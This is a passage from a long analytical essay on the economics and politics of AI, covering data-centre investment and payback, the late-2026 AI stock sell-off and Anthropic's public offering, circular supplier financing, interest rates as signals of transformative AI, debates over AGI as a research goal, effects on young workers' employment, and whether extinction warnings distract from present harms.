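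Anthropic's accounts offer a check on the other assumption, that about half of what customers pay is left to cover the hardware. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about $10 billion of its $17 billion revenue on computing and infrastructure. If the owners of those computers spent a fifth of that on power and upkeep, 47% of what Anthropic's customers paid would be left for the hardware. So half is about right for now, though Anthropic's prices are under pressure. Meta hopes to do much better, and expects that within a year its Muse model will cost less than a tenth of what it does now to run. If every developer manages the same, they will probably have to pass most of the savings on to customers to stay competitive.

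Anthropic's and OpenAI's run rates add up to about $131 billion, less than a third of the $422 billion. That comparison leaves out other revenue, because the same machines also serve Google's and Meta's advertising businesses and thousands of other customers. Cloud revenue is a broader measure. In the third quarter, Google's cloud sales doubled to $30.7 billion and Microsoft's Azure grew 48% to $33.2 billion, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*. Amazon's cloud division grew 39% to $46 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. Together, the three sold about $39 billion more than in the same quarter a year earlier, or $157 billion more at an annual rate. Some of that increase is ordinary storage and databases, and some is money that Anthropic and OpenAI collected from their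 own customers and then paid to the cloud companies, so the $157 billion can't simply be added to the $131 billion.

Repaying the spending of 2026 therefore looks possible, given a few more years of growth like the last one. But the companies intend to keep spending. If they spent $800 billion every year on assets that last five years, then by the fifth year they would be paying for five sets of machines at once. They would need over $1 trillion a year after running costs, or $2.1 trillion in revenue, which is roughly 2% of world output. If productivity rose by 3% worldwide over ten years, the low end of Acemoglu's estimate once corrected, the gain would be worth some $3.3 trillion a year, and AI's sellers would have to collect nearly two thirds of it to break even. For the companies to profit at this scale of spending, either AI must raise growth much more than most economists forecast,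 or its sellers must keep an unusually large share of the benefit.

Amazon's managers believe its cloud division can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach a trillion dollars in yearly revenue within five to ten years.

### The sell-off of October and November

Investors willingly financed all this until the autumn. The Nasdaq index, which contains most of the large American technology companies, peaked on 6 October 2026. On 20 November it fell by more than 5%, its second one-day drop of that size in just over two weeks, leaving it a fifth below its peak. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, had lost nearly half its value, or $2.7 trillion, according to *How much more air can come out of the AI trade?*, an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times. The broader S&P 500 was down by more than a tenth.

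This happened because investors would pay less for each dollar of future profit, not because Nvidia's profits were falling. Three days before the worst of it, the company had published results and sales forecasts well above what analysts expected. A year earlier, Nasdaq shares had cost more than 30 times the profits expected over the next 12 months. By late November they cost less than 20 times, and Nvidia's cost less than nine times. At that price, a company that held its profits steady would earn back its market value within nine years, so investors must have expected Nvidia's profits to shrink or considered them very risky.

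Doubts about AI were only one cause. Nvidia was also in political trouble over the suspected diversion of its chips to China, and interest rates were rising, which makes distant profits worth less today. Daily Sabah reports that Steve Sostick of Interactive Brokers told AFP the midterm elections had also changed the mood, because voters in several places backed restrictions on data centres. Still, investors had already punished companies for spending when results came out in late October. Alphabet's shares fell by about 13% after it reported that cloud sales had doubled but free cash flow was negative $9.1 billion. Demand was plainly there, but shareholders questioned the cost of meeting it.

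In the middle of this, Anthropic went public, selling about 980 million shares at $83 each, above the range it had first proposed. It raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial offering on record. At that price the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting all the shares it may still have to issue, according to The Tech Portal. On 19 November the stock opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. It fell below the $83 offer price within days, but by 3 December it was about 45% above it.

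The recovery is encouraging for Anthropic, but the share price is a noisy guide to its prospects. The public offering covered only around 7% of the company, and contracts bar most earlier shareholders from selling for up to six months. Anthropic also joins the Nasdaq 100 on 21 December, so funds that track the index will have to buy the stock regardless of its prospects (Reuters, 2026).

On 4 December, the Journal's report about OpenAI set off another sell-off. The Nasdaq fell 2.4%, Nvidia 7.8% and Oracle, the software company building data centres for OpenAI, 9.5%. Anthropic rose 4.1%. Even so, the main index of chip shares was still 32% higher than at the start of the year, and the S&P 500 almost 7% higher, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). Investors who bought chip shares in early October had not done as well as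 those who bought in January.

### Will the customers have the money?

Shortly before the fall, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, pointed out a mismatch between two sets of forecasts. Analysts who follow the technology companies selling AI expected those companies' yearly cash flow from operations to double between 2025 and 2028, to around $2.4 trillion. Analysts who follow the companies buying AI expected only modest increases. Slok concluded that either the buyers would do much better than forecast or the sellers would do worse.

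The two forecasts conflict less than they appear to. A firm with $100 million in sales and $90 million in costs might buy AI for $5 million and save $5 million on wages and old software. Its profit would still be $10 million, but the AI company would gain $5 million in revenue. AI revenue could grow this way for years without raising customers' profits, and some of it will come from households, whose finances analysts don't forecast. But a customer that gains nothing has little reason to sign a larger contract. Slok's argument therefore works better as a warning about how long the spending can last than as proof that the forecasts are inconsistent.

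The evidence on customers' profits is mixed. In June, Slok (2026) saw no sign of rising profit margins outside the technology sector. A July chart pack from Apollo (2026) attributes the whole increase in the S&P 500's operating margin since 2007 to technology companies. But Morgan Stanley found that analysts expected margins at firms it classes as "AI adopters" to widen by 4.6 percentage points in 2026 and by about 1.5 points in 2027, more than the market as a whole.

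Both findings can be true, since companies that adopt AI could be gaining while the rest stay flat or decline. Morgan Stanley's evidence is weaker, because its margins are partly forecasts and well-run firms with money to spend may be the ones that adopt AI first. It would be more convincing if the same firms' margins had been rising no faster than their rivals' before they bought any AI. Slok's figures could understate the gains, because they stop in March 2026 and an average over hundreds of companies could easily hide gains at a few dozen. The flat profit figure in McKinsey's survey fits Slok's view better.

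The Economist's article raises another possibility, that firms buy AI to keep up with competitors. If every insurer uses it to process claims more cheaply, competition forces them all to cut premiums, and none earns more than before. But an insurer that refused to buy it would go out of business. AI companies could then make a great deal of money even though the savings went to policyholders. Something similar happened with advertising, which many firms buy mainly because their competitors do, and which made Google and Meta rich.

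The comparison is too favorable to the AI companies. An advertiser who wants to reach people searching for shoes has few alternatives to Google. A firm that wants software written can choose between Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several cheaper models that anyone may download, and switching takes little effort. Google has been taking customers from OpenAI with its newest model, and Amazon released a free model in early December. Customers in an arms race will pay whatever they must, but if the sellers are in one too, prices may not stay far above cost.

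Late income could hurt AI companies' returns even if the optimists are right about the eventual size of the market. In *A Slower AI Payoff Would Be Everyone's Problem* (2026), Slok asks what happens if the payoff takes longer than analysts assume while AI prices keep falling. If investors require a 10% annual return, $100 billion of income that arrives three years late is worth only about as much as $75 billion that arrives on time, and the companies' chips keep ageing during the delay.

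### Suppliers who finance their customers

AI companies have so far covered the gap between spending and income partly by raising money from their own suppliers, which critics call circular financing. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which uses the money to buy $10 billion of chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and the developer gets its chips, but no outside customer has paid for anything.

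The chipmaker has in effect sold its chips for shares. This isn't fraudulent, and if the developer succeeds, the shares may be worth more than cash would have been. But the arrangement makes sales a poor measure of demand. It also concentrates risk, because if the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both a large customer and its investment.

Anthropic, for example, has raised money from its own suppliers. Alongside its public offering, it sold $26 billion of shares to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC, all of which supply it with chips or computing power or make parts for companies that do. Alphabet owns around 13% of Anthropic, which has promised about $121.3 billion to Alphabet's Google Cloud business. Amazon owns nearly 15% and, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, has offered Anthropic a credit line that opens in stages as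 Amazon delivers computing capacity. The practice has spread beyond start-ups. Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with backing from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

These large sums don't show that demand for AI is fake. Anthropic's $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers, including more than 11,900 who had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year. Nearly half of the revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but these companies are mostly selling Anthropic's products to other customers. Public investors supplied about three quarters of the money Anthropic raised in November.

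The more serious worry is how a failure would spread. Slok observes that the chipmakers, the most profitable part of the AI industry, depend on the least profitable part continuing to grow or raise capital (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's plateau is an example. The company had a $50 billion run rate, but when it missed an internal target, shares in Oracle and the data-centre firm CoreWeave fell by around a tenth within hours, because both need OpenAI or companies like it to honour their contracts. Debt makes these links harder to see. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and the European Central Bank has warned that mutual commitments and shared ownership make AI-related debt even more opaque.

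### What interest rates imply about growth and doom

Share prices reflect many expectations, including which company will win and how much competitors will charge. Some economists therefore look to the bond market for clearer evidence of whether investors expect AI to transform the economy at all.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from the reasons people save. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 2040 has little reason to go without today, so she saves less or borrows. Someone who expects AI to have killed everyone by 2040 has no reason to save for that year either. In both cases borrowers have to offer more to attract savings, and the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting expected inflation, goes up. In its simplest textbook form,

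real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + θ × growth,

where θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they become richer. With impatience at 1%, θ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. Growth of 30%, which Chow and colleagues take as their benchmark for beneficial transformative AI, would push it to 31%. Ordinary growth with a 5% yearly risk of extinction would give 8%.

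Share prices can't serve the same purpose, because hope of growth would raise them and fear of extinction would lower them. Even without that fear, the effect would be uncertain, because expecting growth also raises interest rates, which reduces the present value of future profits.

To test whether rates behave this way, Chow and colleagues used bonds whose payments rise with inflation. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. They found a similar link in survey data on inflation expectations from 89 countries. The bond series are short, and 20-year periods that begin a year apart overlap almost completely, so the first result rests on far fewer independent cases than its charts appear to show. The evidence also covers only ordinary swings in growth of a percentage point or two, so the link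 is untested for growth of 30%.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2023. Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low at the time, so they inferred that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or the markets were badly wrong.

Interest rates have risen considerably since then. On 4 December 2026 the ten-year US government bond had a nominal yield of 5.02%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). If investors expect inflation of 2.5%, the real rate is about 2.5%. Under the formula, if investors were sure of eight more years of 2% growth followed by two years of 30%, the ten-year real rate would be about five points higher than with steady 2% growth. With the real rate near 2.5%, bond investors clearly don't think explosive growth before 2037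 is likely. But if they gave that scenario a one-in-ten chance, the rate would rise by only about 0.4 points, which nobody could distinguish from the effects of inflation, government borrowing and the central bank. Bond yields are therefore of limited use to anyone deciding how to prepare for a 10% chance of explosive growth.

Newer work questions whether AI would raise interest rates or lower them. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which AI that automates most labour raises growth from 2% to 11%, while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The simple formula treats the economy as a single person who gets richer, but the people in Maresca's model differ from one another. A translator who expects to lose her income to AI has good reason to put savings somewhere safe, even if the average person is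 about to become rich. An earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), suggests instead that a race to build up wealth before the technology arrives could push rates up.

In Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that growth can take different forms. If much of it came as medical treatments that don't exist yet, people might save more now to afford them later. Cowen has also predicted that real rates will rise because companies building data centres will compete to borrow. Low rates are thus modest evidence that people don't expect explosive growth, and high rates could come from a building boom that ends in losses.

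### Losing money on a useful machine

Bond and share prices reflect what investors expect, not whether AI works. The payback formula shows how investors could lose heavily on machines that remain worth running. Suppose the owners of $800 billion of equipment need $422 billion a year in revenue but bring in only $170 billion. They go bankrupt, and new owners buy everything for $320 billion. At that price, the equipment needs to earn only $84 billion a year after running costs, which takes about $169 billion in revenue. The new owners make their 10%, customers notice very little, and the first investors have lost 60% of their money.

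The British railways went through something similar, but a railway embankment bought cheaply in 1850 was still useful a century later. Most of the money in AI goes into servers that last about six years. After a crash, computing power would be cheap for a while, but then somebody would have to pay full price for the next generation of servers. Investors who had lost heavily might refuse, and progress that depends on ever larger computers would then slow down. A collapse in AI shares would not make today's models any less capable, but it could delay the more capable ones that the developers' larger promises depend on.

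## Is AGI the right target for getting economic value from AI?

If developers are aiming at the wrong target, AI could repay its investors and still be worth less than it might have been. Weather forecasting and machine translation became useful without anyone building a machine that could do most human jobs. Some researchers think AGI is too vague a goal to guide research. Some economists worry that trying to build AI that outperforms people leads companies to replace workers when helping them would be worth more.

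### Six objections to a guiding goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse. One is that people use the same word for different goals and assume they agree, as OpenAI and Microsoft did until they had to write a contract. Another is that vague goals lead to bad experiments. If a researcher claims that a model has "imagination" because it links objects to their surroundings, nobody can say what result would have proved her wrong.

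Definitions of AGI can look purely technical while hiding choices about what matters. For example, a test made up of mathematics and programming problems ranks those skills above calming a frightened patient. Goals can also prevail because of money or luck rather than merit, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues illustrate with OpenAI's "economically valuable work." Another example is the race for top benchmark scores, which earns researchers attention even when the scores are a poor measure of performance in real use.

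The fifth trap, "generality debt", is that developers put off deciding what a system is for because it is supposed to do everything. An engineer can test a bridge against the heaviest traffic it will carry, but a system sold as able to do any task has no normal operating conditions to test it under. The last trap is exclusion. Few organisations can afford the computers, so a handful of companies set goals for systems meant to serve everyone, with little input from other disciplines or from the people affected.

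Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to set specific goals, pursue many of them at once and let more people help choose them. They consider the reply that defining AGI better would be enough. Researchers at Google DeepMind, for instance, have proposed levels of AGI, modelled on those used for self-driving cars, and listed the risks at each level. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues can't rule out that such efforts would help. But they object to giving the whole field a single goal, and they think that is why people like AGI. They also think the term is now too hyped to rescue.

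The paper is persuasive that the term "AGI" causes confusion, but less so that it does much economic harm. Most of the traps are older than the current enthusiasm for AGI, and the paper doesn't measure how much the pursuit of AGI has worsened them. A laboratory that dropped the term would still have reasons to chase benchmarks. The vague goal also hasn't kept Anthropic and OpenAI from building products that customers pay billions of dollars for.

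### AGI as a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread as slowly as earlier technologies, make a related case in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. *AGI is not a milestone* contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb's builders knew at once that it worked, and it helped end a war within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to be neither obvious nor sudden in its effects.

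They argue that OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a state of the world rather than a property of a machine. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people allow it to run large experiments on patients, so no laboratory test could settle the question. Benchmark scores are easier to check, but a system can score well without being very useful. They conclude that businesses and governments would have no reason to change their plans if a company announced AGI.

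They concede that AI could bring sudden changes if it rapidly improved itself, and they want early warning of this. But a system could meet a definition of AGI without having this ability, or have it without meeting the definition, so governments would do better to watch for the ability itself.

This is a good argument against writing AGI into contracts or treating its announcement as an event, but a weaker one against pursuing AGI. It can make sense to pursue a goal that has no clear moment of success, such as becoming fluent in Spanish.

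### What researchers thought in early 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed researchers for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). It received 475 responses, 67% from people working mainly in universities and 19% from corporate researchers. About a fifth of respondents were students.

*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. TechSpot reports that 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly.

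The second result is weaker evidence of opposition to AGI than it may seem. Few people would vote against an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and a researcher could believe that AGI offers the best one. In the same survey, 70% opposed halting AGI research until developers had full safety mechanisms. The sample also may not represent the field, because respondents volunteered and chose which topics to answer questions on. Only 31% answered the questions on robots and other AI with a body, for example, so the percentages on AGI may also come from only some of the 475 respondents.

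The answers also predate most of the growth in METR's time horizons. That growth doesn't prove the respondents wrong, because much of it came from training models to reason and use tools rather than from making them larger. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% accepted the stronger claim that neural networks alone won't be enough. That claim is harder to defend now. Such majorities call for caution because, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out, the field neglected neural networks for decades while industry invested in expert systems, which follow handwritten rules.

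### Replacing a worker to save 5%

AGI might be a poor goal for the economy even if researchers can define and reach it. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether its written answers could pass for a person's. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) argues that too much AI research has since aimed at imitating people. When a machine can do a worker's job, her employer no longer needs her, so she has little power to bargain for a raise. She can claim part of the gain if the machine instead helps her do something new, because her employer still needs her.

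Brynjolfsson thinks helping people also creates more value in total than replacing them. Suppose the ancient Greeks had owned robots that did all the work of their time. They would have had free pottery and plenty of leisure, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. But he sees stronger incentives to replace people than to help them. For example, the US tax system generally treats wages less favourably than income from capital, so a firm can profit from replacing a worker with a machine that is no cheaper before tax.

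In "Automation and New Tasks" (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call a technology "so-so" if it is just good enough to replace workers but barely raises productivity. Self-checkout tills are a common example, since the customer does much of the cashier's work.

Suppose an insurer pays 100 claims clerks $50,000 a year each, and an AI system can do the same work for 5% less. Replacing them all saves the insurer $250,000 a year, and the clerks lose $5 million in wages. If they immediately find equally productive jobs, the economy gains the $250,000. But if they produce 10% less in their new jobs, the economy loses $500,000 to save $250,000, while the insurer still saves money. A system that cut the cost by 80% would displace the same 100 people but save $4 million, which customers and shareholders could spend on other things, creating work elsewhere.

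Something similar can happen to workers as a group. Suppose they receive 60 of every 100 dollars of national income, and AI takes over tasks that earned them three of those dollars. If each task keeps its share of total spending, workers' share falls to 57%, and output must rise by 5.3% for them to earn as much as before. If AI cuts the cost of the automated tasks by 5%, output rises by only about 0.15%, and workers' income falls from $60 to $57.10. If it cuts the cost by 80%, output rises by nearly 5%, and their income still falls, to $59.80.

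New kinds of work can make up for work lost to automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that new tasks for people roughly offset automation in the United States from 1947 to 1987, but not over the next three decades.

AI may produce only so-so automation for a while, because its costs keep falling. If computing costs fall 22% a year, as Aghion and Bunel assume, a system that costs 95% of a worker's wage today would cost about 45% of it after three years. The saving would be large by then, but the clerks would have lost their jobs three years earlier.

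The line between helping and replacing workers is also less clear than Brynjolfsson suggests. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls the distinction vague and undertested. It asks whether subcontracted workers have any bargaining power at Amazon, whose reinvention of the bookshop is one of his examples. A tool built to help workers can also lead to job losses. If an AI assistant lets each customer service agent handle 14% more queries, a call centre with the same number of queries can manage with 12% fewer agents. The outcome depends on both the design of the AI and how many more queries customers bring when service gets cheaper.

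### Are young workers losing out?

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) offers some early evidence from the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month at firms that use ADP. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do, and compares employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with employment in June 2026.

They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

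Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines also fit the distinction between replacing and helping workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on whether people hand tasks over to Claude or use it for help. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users most often handed tasks over, but not where they mostly used Claude for help. In later data, the results for occupations where they mostly used it for help were mixed.

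One possible reason is that beginners bring textbook knowledge, which language models have largely absorbed, while experienced workers know things nobody has written down. If so, a firm that stops hiring beginners saves money now but may run short of experienced staff later.

Other economists doubt that AI is the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed high interest rates. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, point to remote work, which became common in many of the same occupations. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they estimated the two effects together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Joshua Mask, an economist at Temple University, likewise found lower pay for new workers in jobs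 suited to remote work but no consistent harm from exposure to AI (Temple University, *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young*, 2026).

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. The table shows how far employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth, before and after adjusting for other differences between occupations.

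| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work, using Lambert and Schindler's measure | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

Neither interest rates nor remote work explains much of the gap in this sample, but education accounts for about half. After adjusting for all three, the remaining gap could be due to chance. The education result is hard to interpret, because employers might want fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, or because AI can now do the work they used to hire graduates for.

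The timing is also ambiguous. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, so something else must have started it. But the employment gap for young workers at ADP's client firms kept growing until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they can't yet tell how much AI contributed.

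AI probably accounts for some of the 19% gap, though perhaps much less than all of it. Even the full shortfall would amount to only about 1% of all jobs in the sample, because workers under 26 hold less than a tenth of those jobs, and only a little over half of these young workers are in exposed occupations. A loss that small doesn't show that AI has hurt workers overall, but it could matter a great deal to someone who left college in 2025.

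### Why build general systems at all?

General AI systems have often overtaken specialised ones, so developers who avoid many of these problems by building a separate tool for each purpose may end up with worse performance. In 2023 Bloomberg introduced a language model trained largely on financial documents, and researchers soon found that GPT-4, a general model, beat it on most of the financial tests they used. The next year OpenAI prepared a version of its o1 model for an international programming contest and gave it hand-written strategies for choosing among its answers, but it finished near the middle of the field. OpenAI's later and more general o3 passed the gold-medal score on the same problems without those strategies.

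General systems also spread the cost of training across many uses. Suppose one general model costs $2 billion to train and serves 1,000 occupations, or $2 million per occupation. Building a specialised model for every occupation would be cheaper only if the models cost less than $2 million each on average, and many small occupations might never get one. An improvement to the general model reaches all its users at once.

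The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel takes this argument further in a question to Microsoft's Satya Nadella, quoted in the post *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*. If copies of one model worked in every job and kept learning, they could pool what they learned, which human workers can't do. The company with the best model might then pull far ahead of its rivals. That would make AGI much more valuable to its owner than a collection of separate tools. But this depends on whether AI can learn continually from experience, which Narayanan and Kapoor called an open research problem in 2025, and whether customers would let a supplier use what its AI learns in their offices to help their competitors.

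Specialised tools can also remain useful within general systems. AI Snake Oil gives the example of a language model that plays chess badly but can download a chess program and use it to win. The general model contributes by choosing the right tool.

The strongest case for general AI comes from science. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, does in minutes what could take a laboratory months or years, and two of its developers won a share of a Nobel Prize for it. But AlphaFold is a narrow tool, and knowing a protein's shape is only one step towards a drug. Scientists still have to decide which protein to target, design the drug and test it. When Dario Amodei predicts a century of medical progress in a decade, he means with AI that can do nearly everything a biologist does. Narrow tools might not get close to that. However, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that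 producing more findings would speed up science much, because they don't think a lack of new findings is what holds it back.

### Tools instead of AGI

Most of these advantages come from breadth, and a system can be broad without working on its own. In "Keep the Future Human" (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, distinguishes autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks the danger comes from combining all three at a high level. AlphaFold is highly capable but narrow, a self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive, and a chatbot that answers questions is broad but does little without a person. Aguirre would let companies build powerful tools like these but have governments stop them from building systems that combine all three, through limits on computing power and strict legal liability.

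Narayanan and Kapoor also want AI to remain a tool, but they would control how people use it rather than how capable it becomes. They distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what people allow it to do. A very capable model that can't spend money or change a hospital's records without approval has little power. This approach gives up less than Aguirre's, because developers could keep improving their models. But it depends on every user maintaining the restrictions, while Aguirre's limits would bind a few companies and their chip suppliers.

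Neither approach sets a clear boundary. A developer could connect a planning model, a programming model and a web browser, each acceptable by itself, and end up with an autonomous general system. Regulators would therefore have to judge whole products rather than single models.

If AI development stopped at tools, the economy could still get most of the modest gains that most economists forecast, but it could not grow explosively, because people would still have to do too much of the work. Even if AGI would not have brought explosive growth, stopping at tools could still mean a large loss. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median forecast was 2.5% annual growth, while experts expected 4% if AI progressed rapidly. If tools delivered only 2.5% instead of 4%, the American economy would be about 30% smaller after 25 years.

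The loss would start much sooner in work limited by human attention. At the software company He and colleagues studied, requiring people to review every code change would have slowed the work, though staff would have understood more of their own code.

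## Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms or serve as advertising?

Many people who want developers to give up AGI also object to those who warn that it could kill everyone. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with many academics, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics accused the signatories of distracting the public and governments from harm that AI was already doing. They also said the warning worked as advertising, because it implied that a product that might end the world must be very powerful.

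Critics often claim both that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms and that they serve as advertising, but the two claims need different evidence. A professor with nothing to sell could still distract legislators, and a company could use a warning to sell software without changing any legislator's plans.

### The harms that critics want noticed

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because face-recognition software had wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a video of a thief. Three years later they held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours after another false match. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna contrast these arrests with a US Senate meeting in late 2023, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, asked experts for their "p(doom)", or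 probability of doom, and got answers from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call such talk "a ruse" that keeps people from seeing what companies and governments do with AI every day.

*Nature*'s editors had made a similar complaint that June, in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) picks out two of their reasons. The first is that talk of doom encourages countries to race each other to build AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

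Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, object to the beliefs behind the warnings. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism (using technology to overcome the limits of the human body) to longtermism (the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority). They argue that the drive to build AGI has its roots in twentieth-century eugenics, that many of the old prejudices survive among its builders, and that these people use the language of safety to escape accountability. Gebru's institute studies harms that get less attention. TIME reports that much of its work concerns the badly paid workers, many in poorer countries, on whom AI companies depend.

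### What doom headlines do to readers

If warnings of extinction distract people, those who read them should worry less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that all of them would be equally well written.

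Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how serious it would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would probably look statistically significant by chance. An asterisk marks the results that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

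| Rating | First experiment to use the question | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the −0.42 result supports the claim that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with more people. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern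 about AI rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If extinction warnings struggle to win support for their own cause, they seem unlikely to take much support away from other causes.

This is good evidence about readers, but *Nature*'s complaint was mostly about institutions. A survey respondent can become more worried about every risk at once, but a ministry that hires a specialist in biological weapons can't spend the same salary on a specialist in hiring discrimination. Experiments in which people read five headlines in one sitting also can't show what years of news coverage would do. According to the University of Zurich, Hoes herself concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes well beyond this when it cites the experiments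 to declare the distraction charge untrue.

### Laws, budgets and news

Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence, in politics or business, that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Google searches for AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction spread, and organisations working on AI ethics kept receiving funding.

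These examples show that present harms kept some attention, but not how much they would have had if nobody had talked about extinction. To find that out, someone would have to compare, for instance, what the same foundations funded before and after 2023, or how newspapers divided their coverage. The question was still open in September 2026, when the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) listed funding, expertise and regulatory attention among the things that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't settle. (One of Swoboda's co-authors, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre's campaign group.)

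Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that the warnings brought in investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains both the money and the fear. They are probably right about 2023, but *Nature*'s editors have a better case over a longer period than they allow, because the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic cited the dangers of AI as a reason to start companies that would build it more carefully. Fear of AI has therefore led to some investment in building it, though this doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to protecting people like Robert Williams.

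The drafting of the European Union's AI Act is a clearer case of lawmakers focusing on the wrong danger. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) recounts that early drafts treated emotion AI, software that claims to read people's feelings, mainly as a tool for manipulating whole populations. Campaigners turned the drafters' attention to harm the software was already doing, and the final law bans most uses of it in workplaces and schools. A dramatic fear did distort the early drafts, but it was not a fear of extinction.

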